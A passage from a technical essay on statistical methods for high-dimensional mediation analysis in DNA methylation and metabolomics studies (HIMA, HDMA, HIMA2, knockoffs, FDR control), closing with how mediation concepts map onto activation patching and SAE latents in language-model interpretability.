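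The word "sure" refers to a theorem. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, proved that under certain conditions, the probability that every important variable survives approaches 1 as the sample grows. The conditions exclude some awkward cases. An unimportant variable that is highly correlated with an important one can outrank a weaker important one, and a variable can matter a great deal in the joint model while having no correlation with the outcome by itself. In one of their simulations, the outcome was

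5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ − 10.6X₄ + noise,

where X₄ had a correlation of 0.71 with every other variable. X₄ has the largest coefficient, but its correlations with the first three exactly cancel its own effect. With 1,000 variables and 70 observations, screening never kept all four real variables in 200 simulated datasets. Fan and Lv's remedy is to select a few variables, subtract what they explain from the outcome, and screen the remaining variables against what is left. This found all four every time, but HIMA screens only once.

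**Penalised regression.** HIMA then fits the survivors together, minimising the squared error plus a penalty for each coefficient. The best-known penalty, the lasso, is λ|β|, where λ sets its strength. It pushes small coefficients to exactly zero but also shrinks the large ones. HIMA uses the minimax concave penalty (MCP) instead:

λ|β| − β²/(2δ) if |β| is at most λδ, and λ²δ/2 if it is larger.

The penalty rises more and more slowly and then stays flat, so there is no reason to shrink a coefficient that is already large. With uncorrelated, standardised candidates, λ = 0.1 and δ = 3, the two penalties have these effects:

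| Unpenalised estimate | Lasso | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Finally, HIMA fits an ordinary regression to the candidates with non-zero coefficients, which gives each one a pβ. It takes each candidate's pα from the alpha regressions and applies the joint significance test, which uses the larger of the two p-values.

Clark-Boucher and colleagues point out that the refitted p-values are likely to be too small, because the same data were used to choose the candidates. Screening alone makes this a serious problem. If none of 450,000 sites had a beta path, the 106 sites that passed screening would still all have single-site p-values below about 0.00024, because screening keeps the most extreme sites.

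### How screening on the beta path loses mediators

HIMA's first step ranks sites by their beta paths and ignores their alpha paths. In an invented study of 300 people and 450,000 sites, every estimate has a standard error of 0.06. One true mediator has a strong alpha path of 0.5 and a weak beta path of 0.15, and the study estimates both correctly. The mediator's beta z-score is 0.15/0.06 = 2.5. About 1.2% of sites with no beta path, or about 5,600 sites, will get a larger z-score by chance. HIMA keeps only the top 106 sites, so it drops the mediator.

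Ranking by the product of the two estimates would keep the mediator. Its product is 0.075. To match that, a site with neither path would need two z-scores whose product is above 20, which practically never happens. Sites with only an alpha path are the most likely to outrank the mediator. If smoking changes 1,000 other sites just as strongly, about 12 of them will have a larger product by chance, so the mediator will still be well inside the top 105.

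### What HDMA and HIMA2 change

HDMA keeps HIMA's outline but replaces the penalty. In *Testing Mediation Effects in High-Dimensional Epigenetic Studies*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2019) keep only N/log(N) candidates, or 53 for N = 300, and fit them with the debiased lasso. An ordinary lasso estimate is biased towards zero and has no simple standard error. To correct the estimate for candidate j, the method predicts j's methylation from the other candidates and keeps the residual, the part they can't predict. It then estimates β from the relationship between this residual and the outcome. The residual still overlaps slightly with the other candidates, so the method uses their lasso coefficients to subtract their influence. Suppose the raw estimate is 0.50, and one other candidate has a lasso coefficient of 2 and an overlap of 0.1. The corrected estimate is 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. In large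 samples these estimates are approximately normal, so every retained candidate gets a p-value without refitting.

Gao and colleagues compared HDMA and HIMA in simulations with four true mediators. With 600 people and 1,000 uncorrelated candidates, both methods detected the first mediator 96.5% of the time. When neighbouring candidates had a correlation of 0.8, HDMA still detected it 95.1% of the time, but HIMA did so only 72.7% of the time. However, HDMA accepts any candidate whose two p-values are below 0.05, with no correction for the number of tests.

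*HIMA2* (Perera, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the debiased lasso, screens candidates on the product of the estimated α and β, and replaces the uniform null distribution for the larger p-value with HDMT's mixture null. MedFix, another relative of HIMA, uses an adaptive lasso, which penalises a coefficient less if a preliminary fit found it to be large.

| Method | Kept for N = 300 | Screens on | Joint model | Final decision |
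|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMA | 106 | β | MCP, then refit | Joint significance, corrected for multiple tests |
| HDMA | 53 | β, or α for yes/no outcomes | Debiased lasso | Both p-values below 0.05 |
| HIMA2 | 105 (rounded down) | α × β | Debiased lasso | Mixture null, FDR |

Perera and colleagues simulated 1,000 or 5,000 candidates, five of them true mediators, and set a target FDR of 5%. With 300 people and 5,000 uncorrelated candidates, HIMA2 detected 80% of the mediators, HDMA 77% and HIMA 62%, but HDMA's FDR was 30%. Across all settings, HDMA's FDR ranged from 10% to 37% and HIMA2's from 0.3% to 6.3%, while HIMA's stayed below 3.5%.

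HIMA2 could do much worse when many candidates have an alpha path but no beta path, and these simulations included only one such candidate. Suppose smoking changes 1,000 sites equally strongly and none of them affects the lungs. Their products then differ only because of chance variation in the estimated β, so the 105 survivors are the sites with the largest chance values. About one of the 1,000 will have a pβ below 0.001, and it will be among the survivors. Under the mixture null, the survivors are treated as an unselected group of 105, so the expected number of false positives at that threshold is only 0.1. If p-values from the joint model resemble the single-site ones, the estimated FDR will be about ten times too low. This scenario is plausible because smoking does alter many sites.

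### How many mediators do they find?

Clark-Boucher and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 2,000 candidates and either 1,000 or 2,500 people. In the sparse settings, 20 candidates were true mediators, 60 had only an alpha path, and 60 had only a beta path. The researchers used their knowledge of which candidates were true mediators to keep each method's share of false discoveries below 10%, so the comparison measures how well the methods rank candidates, not whether their own thresholds are reliable.

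With 2,500 people, BSLMM found the most mediators, 45%. This Bayesian method assumes that most effects come from a narrow normal distribution and a few from a wide one. HDMA came second with about 32%. When the mediators together explained 5% of the variation in the outcome instead of 10%, BSLMM found 25% and HDMA about 22%. BSLMM did badly when every candidate had at least a small effect. In the hardest such setting, with 1,000 people, the best method, HIMA, found 9% of the strong mediators. A genome-wide study has hundreds of times more candidates and often fewer people.

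Hoffman, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Methods for High-Dimensional Mediation in Metabolomics Data*, tested HIMA, HDMA and a simpler method called "meet in the middle" on simulated metabolites, the small molecules in blood and tissue. "Meet in the middle" separately finds the metabolites associated with the exposure and those associated with the outcome, then keeps the overlap. They varied the number of metabolites (200, 400 or 600), the share of true mediators (2%, 5% or 10%), the strength of both paths (0.1 or 0.3), the correlations and the sample size (up to 1,000), and simulated each combination 1,000 times.

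Sensitivity, the share of true mediators detected, ranged from under 25% to 100%. It was about 50% or less when effects were weak and there were few people or many metabolites. Specificity, the share of non-mediators correctly rejected, was above 90% for every method, and Hoffman and colleagues conclude from this that all three robustly identify true mediators. That doesn't follow when mediators are rare, because false findings can then outnumber true ones even at high specificity. Suppose 12 of 600 metabolites are mediators. A method with 90% specificity would wrongly select 59 of the other 588, and if it detected half the mediators, 59 of its 65 findings would be false. Even at 97%, the lower end for meet in the middle, 18 of 24 would be false. Both examples are worst cases.

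The methods also tended to underestimate the total indirect effect. The true total was 5.4, from 60 mediators that each contributed 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Meet in the middle underestimated it by up to 5.2, HIMA by up to 3.8, and HDMA by up to 3.6. Hoffman and colleagues recommend running HIMA alongside meet in the middle and focusing on metabolites that both select.

### Do different methods select the same sites?

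Agreement between methods is a popular safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks. Clark-Boucher and colleagues also searched for methylation sites that carry the effect of education on long-term blood sugar, using the same 963 people as Du and colleagues. They first narrowed the 402,339 sites to the 2,000 most strongly associated with education, and then to 141 for the methods that needed a shorter list. HIMA, MedFix and BSLMM each selected 3 sites, HDMA selected 11, and pathway lasso selected 141. The researchers highlighted the 11 sites that at least two methods selected.

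Pathway lasso, however, selected every site it was given. Any site that HIMA, HDMA or MedFix selected was therefore automatically selected by at least two methods, and the 11 highlighted sites are exactly the ones HDMA selected. HIMA and MedFix selected the same three of these 11 sites, but all three methods are closely related. No other method selected BSLMM's three sites. Estimates of how much of education's effect passes through methylation differed even more, with 17% from HIMA, 36% from MedFix and 65% from HDMA.

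Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same rule to look for DNA methylation sites in blood that might mediate the association between air pollution and markers of Alzheimer's disease. They studied 536 people with normal cognition. The exposure was fine particles in the air around their homes, and the outcome was the level of the protein fragment Aβ42 in their spinal fluid, which tends to fall as Alzheimer's disease develops. Of 661,869 methylation sites, 1,967 met the rule by having p-values below 0.05 on both paths. The researchers kept the 898 whose indirect effect was negative, in line with pollution's overall association with lower Aβ42.

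If no site had either path and the two p-values were independent, about 1,655 sites (0.05 × 0.05 × 661,869) would pass the first filter by chance, and about 827 of those would have a negative product. So chance could account for most of the 898.

The researchers then applied five methods to these sites. They counted a site as active if its estimated effect was non-zero and its uncorrected p-value was below 0.05. DACT, which tests sites one at a time, selected 111. HIMA selected 13, HIMA2 nine, HDMA five and MedFix four. Together, the five methods selected 133 different sites, of which nine were on two lists and none on three.

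Nine matches is not much more than the roughly four expected by chance from five random lists of these lengths drawn from 898 sites. Five of the nine involved DACT, which selected 111 sites, and a random list of that length would have matched the other four lists about 3.8 times. The remaining four matches were all between HIMA and one of its variants, HDMA or MedFix. HIMA2 shared only one site with any other method.

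Ma and colleagues reasonably describe the two-vote rule as a screening strategy, not formal statistical inference. They then tested the nine sites individually with a causal mediation model, and eight had significant indirect effects. But they ran these tests on the same 536 people whose data they had used to select the sites, so the results provide little evidence that the findings would replicate.

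### Confounders that nobody measured

A joint regression adjusts only for the candidates it contains and the confounders that researchers measured. Inflammation, for example, might alter methylation at a site and separately damage the lungs. If nobody measured inflammation, the site will appear to have a beta path, and a larger study will only make that path more significant. Screening can also reintroduce confounding, because the model can no longer adjust for a discarded site that affects the outcome.

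Clark-Boucher and colleagues added a hidden variable to their simulations that influenced the exposure, the outcome and some of the mediators. As the hidden variable grew stronger, the joint methods estimated the mediators' contributions less accurately, but they still performed better than one-at-a-time testing. *High-dimensional mediation analysis for continuous outcome with confounders using overlap weighting method* weights people to balance the exposed and unexposed groups, which can improve the adjustment for measured confounders but doesn't address hidden ones.

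Hoffman and colleagues argue that the assumption that the exposure affects no confounder of the mediator and the outcome is almost impossible to satisfy in metabolism, because molecules turn into one another. If pollution changes the level of glutamic acid, and glutamic acid affects both the related molecule GABA and the outcome, the assumption fails for GABA. Perera and colleagues defend a related assumption, that methylation at one site does not directly change methylation at another. They argue that sites are more likely to be linked through gene activity or common causes such as inflammation.

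Another problem, which the study of education and blood sugar left open, is that the outcome may have influenced the mediator. Perera and colleagues avoided this in a study of 1,042 blood samples from the American CARDIA cohort by using smoking at year 10, methylation at year 15 and lung function at year 20. The gaps also give smoking time to change other things that affect both methylation and the lungs, although Perera and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter over five years.

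HIMA2 found two sites in these data at an FDR of 5%, and HIMA found one of the two. Neither method found cg05575921, the smoking-related site that Zhang and colleagues had identified with HIMA in the Normative Aging Study. Smoking was strongly associated with methylation at this site, but methylation was not significantly associated with lung function. Perera and colleagues suggest that the CARDIA participants, whose average age was 45 compared with 74 in the older study, were too young for their lung function to differ much. Another possibility is that methylation at the site reflects people's actual smoking more accurately than their own reports do. It would then predict lung function among people who report the same amount of smoking, even if it had no effect on the lungs. The association would be stronger after decades of unreported differences in smoking.

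## What happens when the mediators are correlated?

Neighbouring CpG sites tend to gain and lose methylation together, so signal leaks from a real mediator to its neighbours, as it did from site A to site B in the earlier example. Suppose mediator 1 has a beta path of 0.5 and mediator 2 has none, but among people with the same exposure, the two have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. A researcher who tests mediator 2 alone will find a beta path of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. More data will not remove this leakage, because 0.4 is the true coefficient in a regression that leaves out mediator 1.

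The leak can reach several neighbours on each side. If the correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step along the chromosome, the apparent beta paths of successive neighbours are 0.40, 0.32, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. With 600 people and an outcome whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, all five would typically have p-values below 0.001, and so would the five on the other side. A neighbour also needs an alpha path to pass a mediation test, but if the exposure shifts the whole stretch of DNA, all ten neighbours will pass along with the one real mediator.

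### Two definitions of a true finding

Whether those ten companions are false discoveries depends on the definition. Under the marginal definition, a site has a beta path if it is associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. All 11 sites then count as mediators, and the FDP is 0. Under the joint definition, the association must remain when all the other candidates are held fixed. Only one site qualifies, and the FDP is 10/11, or 91%.

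Both definitions are useful. Mediator 2 may work nearly as well as mediator 1 in a blood test that tracks the harm an exposure has done, but a drug that resets methylation at mediator 2 will achieve nothing. The joint definition is closer to the causal question, but it depends on what the researchers measured. If their equipment misses mediator 1, mediator 2 becomes a true finding under the joint definition too.

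Published error rates are therefore hard to compare. Xu and Chan tested their two-stage method on mediators in blocks of 10, 50 or 100, with a correlation of 0.3 within each block. They generated the outcome from a joint model but scored the results by marginal effects, and found that the FWER stayed close to its target. Marginal scoring is fair for a method that tests candidates one at a time, but it counts leaked signals as correct. *FDR Controlled Multiple Testing for Union Null Hypotheses* (2021) uses a stricter definition than the usual joint one, requiring a mediator to be linked to the exposure, as well as the outcome, with the other candidates held fixed.

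### Lin's benchmark

In *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*, published in October 2026, Wan-Yu Lin measured how correlation affects HIMA, HDMA, HIMA2 and a simpler procedure called HDMTS. HDMTS starts with HDMT, which tests sites one at a time, and puts every site that passes an FDR of 5% into a single outcome regression. It then drops sites that add too little to the fit and sites for which the others explain more than 80% of the variation.

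Lin simulated 1,000 or 5,000 candidates in 300 or 600 people, with a correlation of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 between neighbouring candidates, and repeated each combination 1,000 times. The effects were the same as in Perera and colleagues' simulations. Sites 1 to 5 were true mediators, with alpha and beta paths between 0.15 and 0.35. Site 6 had only a beta path and site 7 only an alpha path, both set to 0.10. Lin scored the results by the joint definition.

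| Method | Power | FDP (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| HIMA | Generally below HDMA and HIMA2 | Lowest of the four |
| HDMA | Generally above HIMA | Below 5% |
| HIMA2 | Generally above HIMA, but falls as correlation rises | Slightly above 5% with many candidates per person and no correlation |
| HDMTS | Generally highest, with a peak at 0.25 to 0.5 and a sharp drop at 0.75 | Modestly above 5%, especially at 0.5 |

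HDMA's FDR is much lower here than in the tests by Perera and colleagues, probably because Lin replaced HDMA's original uncorrected rule with a 5% FDR cutoff.

HDMTS controlled false discoveries less well when the beta paths were weak. Its FDP ranged from 5% to 10% when Lin halved them and from 4% to 12% when Lin cut them to a third. Halving the alpha paths did less harm, and HDMTS then had the highest power with its FDP mostly on target. Lin attributes the excess false discoveries to leakage combined with the procedure's tendency to keep sites. The other three methods were more conservative, but when effects were weak they often reported no discoveries, which counts as an FDP of 0 and lowers their average.

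The benchmark probably understates leakage. Site 7 is the only non-mediator with an alpha path, so leakage alone can turn only that site into an apparent mediator. Lin's coefficients give it a leaked beta path of about 0.05, 0.20 and 0.54 for correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A method that reports site 7 along with all five true mediators has an FDP of 17%. In real data, an exposure such as smoking can alter many neighbouring sites, and leakage could make each of them look like a mediator.

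Lin also applied the four methods to about 860,000 sites in 2,366 people from the Taiwan Biobank, looking for sites that mediate the effect of body mass index (BMI) on fasting glucose.

| Method | Sites selected | Indirect effect through cg19693031 (mg/dL per unit of BMI) |
|---|---|---|
| HDMA | 7 | 0.070 |
| HIMA | 3 | 0.067 |
| HDMTS | 2 | 0.130 |
| HIMA2 | 1 | 0.088 |

All four methods selected cg19693031, in the gene TXNIP, which earlier studies had linked to glucose and diabetes. Their estimates of how much of the effect it carries differ by a factor of two. HDMTS gives the largest estimate, and its final model contained only one other site, so some of that estimate may reflect correlated sites that the model left out. Lin notes that without knowing the true effect, one can't tell whether HDMTS overestimates it or the other methods underestimate it.

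Testing one site at a time with HDMTS produced 73 sites at an FDR of 5%, and the joint regression then kept two. Many of the other 71 could still be true findings under the marginal definition.

### Removing what the mediators share

Some correlation comes from a hidden cause that moves many sites at once. Blood, for example, is a mixture of cell types with different methylation patterns, so a change in the mixture shifts sites all over the genome. Shi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, estimate such shared factors from the data and remove them. Their method, FADMT, works as follows:

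1. Regress each mediator on the exposure. This gives the alpha path and its p-value, and leaves a residual that the exposure doesn't explain.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the residuals. This finds the pattern of joint variation that explains the most variance, then the next, and so on. If their strengths are 90, 60, 40, 2 and 1.8, the largest relative drop comes after the third, so the method treats three patterns as shared factors. It subtracts them, which leaves the part of each mediator that is its own.
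3. Regress the outcome on the exposure, the factors and these remaining parts, using a debiased lasso like HDMA's. This gives the p-value for the beta path.
4. Take the larger p-value for each mediator and set the threshold with a mixture null, as HDMT does.

Shi and colleagues simulated 300 people and 500 candidates. The exposure affected 250 of the candidates, but only 10 of those affected the outcome, so there were 240 places where a leak could create a false mediator. The target FDR was 10%. They ran the same procedure with and without the factor step:

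| Correlation among mediators | FDR without | FDR with | Power without | Power with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 6.5% | 100% | 91.5% |
| 0.8 between neighbours, fading with distance | 9.2% | 5.7% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Slowly fading | 9.2% | 7.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Three shared factors | 11.1% | 7.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 between every pair | 20.4% | 7.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

These figures are for one way of debiasing the lasso. With a faster alternative, the FDR in the last row was 64% without the factor step and 9.7% with it. HIMA and HIMA2 also often exceeded the target FDR when the mediators shared factors or were all equally correlated.

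Removing factors barely reduces power when shared factors exist, but reduces it by up to nine percentage points when they don't. Part of that loss comes with a lower FDR. The method assumes that each factor affects a large share of the mediators, that little correlation remains after removing the factors, and that few mediators affect the outcome. It also assumes that very few candidates have only a beta path. The data on eating fish and colorectal adenoma may violate this last assumption. FADMT would treat substances with only a beta path as having neither path and could underestimate the FDR.

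Adjusting for shared factors can also remove the mechanism itself. If an exposure harms people by shifting their mix of blood cells, that shift is a shared factor, and FADMT will adjust for it instead of reporting it.

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 811 breast cancer samples, looking for methylation sites that mediate the effect of age on the activity of a gene involved in cell growth. They found three at an FDR of 10%. But they had first cut 299,813 sites to 1,000 by ranking them by the product of their correlations with age and with the gene's activity in the same samples, and the 10% FDR doesn't account for that selection.

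### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a mediator that acts as a negative control. Researchers generate it from the mediators without using the outcome, so it has no effect of its own. It must correlate with the other mediators exactly as the original does. In the example at the start of this section, the copy of mediator 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with mediator 1, just as mediator 2 does. Any signal that mediator 2 picks up from mediator 1 therefore appears equally in the copy.

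The researcher fits one model of the outcome to all the originals and copies together and gives each an importance score, such as the size of its lasso coefficient. The statistic W is the original's score minus the copy's. For a mediator with no beta path, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The selection threshold is the smallest t for which

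(1 + number of candidates with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target FDR. If 20 candidates have W above 0.3 and one has W below −0.3, the estimated FDP is 2/20, or 10%. The Joint Mirror Procedure counts mirror images in a similar way, but it needs p-values. As *Is Seeing Believing?* points out, knockoffs control the FDR in samples of any size without valid p-values for individual variables. Interpretability researchers have since tried them on SAE latents.

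Because of the 1 in the formula, the estimate can't fall below 1 divided by the number of findings, even if no candidate has a large negative W. At an FDR of 10%, the procedure must therefore report at least ten mediators or none, and at 5% it must report at least twenty or none. It could never report only the five mediators in Lin's simulations at either level.

Correlation also reduces power by making each copy more like its original, so that a real mediator has more difficulty outscoring its copy. For two normally distributed mediators with a correlation of r, the requirements on the copies mean that each copy must have a correlation of at least 2r − 1 with its original, if both pairs are treated alike. This minimum is 0.6 when r is 0.8, and 0.9 when r is 0.95.

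According to *Gradient boosting with knockoff filters*, the original 2015 knockoff method needed more samples than variables and a linear model of the outcome. A 2018 version, model-X, extends to high dimensions, but its guarantee requires knowing the mediators' distribution, which is difficult with thousands of correlated variables. *CoxMDS* describes an alternative for survival data that avoids building copies. This method repeatedly splits people at random into two groups, compares the two groups' estimates, and combines the results across splits.

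Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*, build separate knockoffs for the alpha and beta paths. For the alpha path, they generate a copy of each mediator that is independent of the exposure given the measured confounders, then compare how well the original and the copy predict the exposure. For the beta path, they generate copies of all the mediators together, given the exposure and confounders, and fit a model of the outcome. They multiply the two differences between original and copy to get W. If either path is missing, its difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and so is the product, so the threshold works as before.

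"Model-free" means that the outcome model can take any form, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture interactions. The guarantee still requires many mediators whose alpha statistics are only weakly dependent, a condition that strongly correlated mediators may not satisfy. In theory, the nonlinear version also needs separate data for the two paths, although the FDR stayed under control in the simulations without data splitting.

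Those simulations used 1,000 people and a target FDR of 20%. When the outcome depended only on interactions between pairs of mediators, the method found 75% to 87% of the true mediators with an FDR of 8% to 12%. None of the five competing methods found more than 17%, but they look for individual effects and these data had almost none. Wang and colleagues describe the methods' performance in linear settings as similar. Correlation reduced power in another nonlinear test with 400 mediators, from 83% to 90% without correlation to 62% to 73% when every pair had a correlation of 0.3.

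They also looked for brain measurements that might explain sex differences in cognitive decline, using scans of 1,097 people with mild cognitive impairment. With a lasso for the beta path, the method selected five of 555 measurements for each of three cognitive tests. Each set of five included volumes of the hippocampus and amygdala. At an FDR of 20%, five is the shortest list the threshold above allows.

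### Testing groups instead of sites

If mediators 1 and 2 belong to the same gene and the researcher only claims that the gene contains a mediator, leakage between them does no harm. *Gene set mediation analysis in high-dimensional epigenetic studies* (Gao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) extends HDMA to gene-level claims with a method called gHDMA. It fits a smooth curve to each person's methylation along a gene and summarises the curves with a few uncorrelated components. It keeps the genes most strongly associated with the exposure, then runs a debiased lasso on all their components to get a beta p-value for each component.

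The method combines the p-values within a gene using Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms. For example, component p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 combine to 0.009, so several weak signals can produce a stronger one. The gene's final p-value is the larger of its alpha and beta p-values.

In simulations, power was 67% to 78% with 200 people and at least 95% with 400. It hardly differed between genes with 50 sites and genes with 500. With exactly one path present, false positives occurred 3% to 6% of the time at a nominal 5% level. However, Gao and colleagues computed the p-values by ordinary multiple regression on a simulated gene, so the results don't test the screening and lasso steps. They acknowledge that no theory yet covers the whole procedure, and warn that summarising a gene can dilute a weak signal confined to a few sites.

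Gao and colleagues applied the method to real data from 283 people and 13,869 genes, with childhood maltreatment as the exposure and adult depression as the outcome. No gene passed an FDR of 5%. They instead highlight three genes whose uncorrected p-values were below 0.05 in all four of their analyses, which kept 26, 51, 101 or 201 genes after screening. This agreement is weak evidence, because the analyses use the same people and overlapping lists of genes. Among 201 genes already selected for their alpha paths, about 10 would have a beta p-value below 0.05 by chance, and the method found 16.

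Another approach uses correlation to help select individual mediators. In *High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis for Generalized Linear Models Using Bayesian Variable Selection*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that an exposure that changes one mediator probably changes its correlates too. Their model gives each mediator a prior probability of having an alpha path and raises it when correlated mediators appear to have one. Suppose a mediator's starting probability is 10% and the strength of this influence is 1. Three other mediators that appear to have alpha paths, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the first, then raise its probability to 33%. The model allows a beta path only for mediators with an alpha path, and estimates the beta paths jointly.

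With 1,000 people and 300 mediators whose average correlation was only about 0.1, this prior raised the share of true mediators found from 59% to 71% and lowered the share of selections that were false from 27% to 11%. It made no difference when the mediators were independent. When Bae and colleagues simulated 466 people with correlations copied from real blood metabolites, the share of true mediators found rose from 29% to 50%, but 28% of the selections were still false.

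The method selects any mediator whose probability of having both paths exceeds 50%, without targeting a particular FDR, so a selected mediator can have a nearly even chance of being false. The strength of the neighbours' influence also needs careful tuning, because beyond a certain point a small increase makes the number of selected mediators jump.

Bae and colleagues applied the model to 298 metabolites that might link a Mediterranean diet to lower insulin resistance, and it selected four. Without the correlation-guided prior, the same model selected eight, and only one metabolite was on both lists.

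## Does mediation analysis carry over from people to neural networks?

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a first attempt to apply mediation analysis to language models. In their main example, given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They wanted to know which neurons and attention heads carry this change.

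The terms correspond as follows:

| Term | In a study of people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person | A pair of prompts |
| Exposure | Smoking or not smoking | Which prompt of the pair the model reads |
| Mediator | Methylation at one site | The activation of one component |
| Outcome | Lung function | The preference for one answer over another |
| Alpha path | Effect of smoking on methylation | Change in the activation when the prompt changes |
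| Beta path | Effect of methylation on the lungs, at equal smoking | Change in the answer when the activation changes and the prompt doesn't |

Vig and colleagues used the ratio of the two probabilities as the outcome. Later researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logarithm of that ratio.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) extends this scheme to interpretability as a whole, sorting methods by the mediators they use. A methylation study takes its mediators from biology, but an interpretability researcher has to choose between layers, heads, neurons and learned directions such as SAE latents. A model has few layers, so testing them all is easy, but each layer does so many jobs that a positive result explains little. Directions can match a single concept more closely. However, there are infinitely many of them, so researchers have to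 train something like an SAE to get a finite list of candidates, which then depends on that training.

### The natural indirect effect

The definition that both papers use comes from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find the indirect effect for one patient, withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Any change in the disease then comes from the aspirin. Averaged over patients, this is the natural indirect effect:

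NIE = average of [Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))]

Here x* is the baseline (no drug) and x is the exposure (the drug). M(x) is the mediator's value under x, and Y(x*, m) is the outcome when the exposure is x* and the mediator is m.

The difficult term is Y(x*, M(x)), a patient's health without the drug but with the amount of aspirin they would take on it. Pearl points out that learning how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug requires treating them, after which they are no longer untreated. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) calls this quantity "cross-world" because it needs outcomes from two different worlds and no real experiment can observe it.

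With a language model, one can run both x and x*, and activation patching does this. A run on x gives M(x). A run on x* with M(x) patched in gives Y(x*, M(x)), and an ordinary run on x* gives Y(x*, M(x*)). The difference between these two outputs, averaged over many pairs of prompts, is the natural indirect effect. In the invented landmark example, it is the 6 points that the patch recovered, out of a total effect of 8.

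Suppose that patching in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, only reduces the lead of "Paris" from 4 to 3. The component then has an effect of 6 when it restores the answer and 1 when its removal damages the answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap, here −5, is an interaction, meaning that the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The paper follows a convention that uses "natural indirect effect" for the damaging direction and "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's version, so two papers can use the same name for different quantities.

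A component's restoring and damaging effects can differ greatly. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a head that had the largest restoring effect of all 144 heads (2.58) but only the twelfth-largest damaging effect (0.29). Redundancy between components can cause such differences. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, ranking the heads by either effect gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger version of GPT-2.

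The usual regressions for mediation analysis in genomics assume that the exposure and the mediator don't interact. In a neural network, researchers don't need this assumption because they can measure the interaction exactly with two ordinary runs and two patched runs.

### What becomes easier

Human studies also depend on the assumptions about confounders described earlier, and randomising the exposure guarantees only some of them. *Sampling weighting strategies in causal mediation analysis* explains that the mediator and the outcome may still share unmeasured confounders, or confounders that the exposure affects.

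Patching removes the confounding between the patched component and the answer, because the researcher sets the component's value. The last of these assumptions fails almost everywhere in a network. Components in early layers respond to the prompt, then influence both the patched component and, by other routes, the answer. A regression would need to separate these effects, but patching measures Y(x*, M(x)) directly.

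Vig and colleagues also note that they avoid the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. A network can be run both ways on the same prompts, so the patching score for a given pair of prompts has essentially no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from generalising to other prompts, because even exact scores vary considerably from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the target as the average score over a distribution of prompt pairs, which researchers estimate from a sample.

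Researchers can write prompts much more easily than they can recruit patients. Vig and colleagues made 2,873 prompts by putting 169 professions into 17 sentence templates, nearly eleven times the number of women in Fasanelli and colleagues' first sample. But prompts that share a template are not independent observations. If a component's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of its estimated average effect across sentences in general can't fall below 0.1/√17, or about 0.024, however many professions the researchers add.

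### A simpler null hypothesis

In genomics, researchers estimate the alpha and beta paths separately, so the null hypothesis of no mediation covers three cases: alpha is zero, beta is zero, or both are. Patching measures both paths at once. If the component doesn't respond to the change of prompt, the patch overwrites its activation with the same value and the answer stays the same. The answer also stays the same if the component responds but the answer doesn't depend on it. All three cases therefore give a score of zero.

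The null hypothesis is then that the average score is zero, and an ordinary test, the average score divided by its standard error, is enough. Methods like HDMT are unnecessary here, because they exist to fix a test built from two p-values that is too conservative when both paths are missing. This is a short inference from the definitions, not a published result.

The analogy with mediation analysis holds only if the patched value comes from the other prompt in the pair. Mueller and colleagues list two common alternatives, setting the component to zero or setting it to its average over many texts. Neither tests the alpha path, which is the effect of the prompt on the component. A head that keeps sentences grammatical might respond identically to "nurse" and "man", but setting it to zero could still change the balance between "he" and "she", so the head would wrongly appear to carry the difference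 between the two prompts.

### When the composite null comes back

Researchers often search for useful latents without patching. They first look for latents that respond to a certain kind of text, then test whether amplifying them changes, or "steers", what the model writes. A latent has to pass both tests, so the composite null applies again.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a pipeline of this kind. It ranks latents by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones and keeps the top 300. It then clamps each latent to a fixed value on a separate set of prompts and discards those whose clamping changes the model's output probabilities by less than 0.01 in total. The first step tests something like the alpha path, and the second tests something like the beta path.

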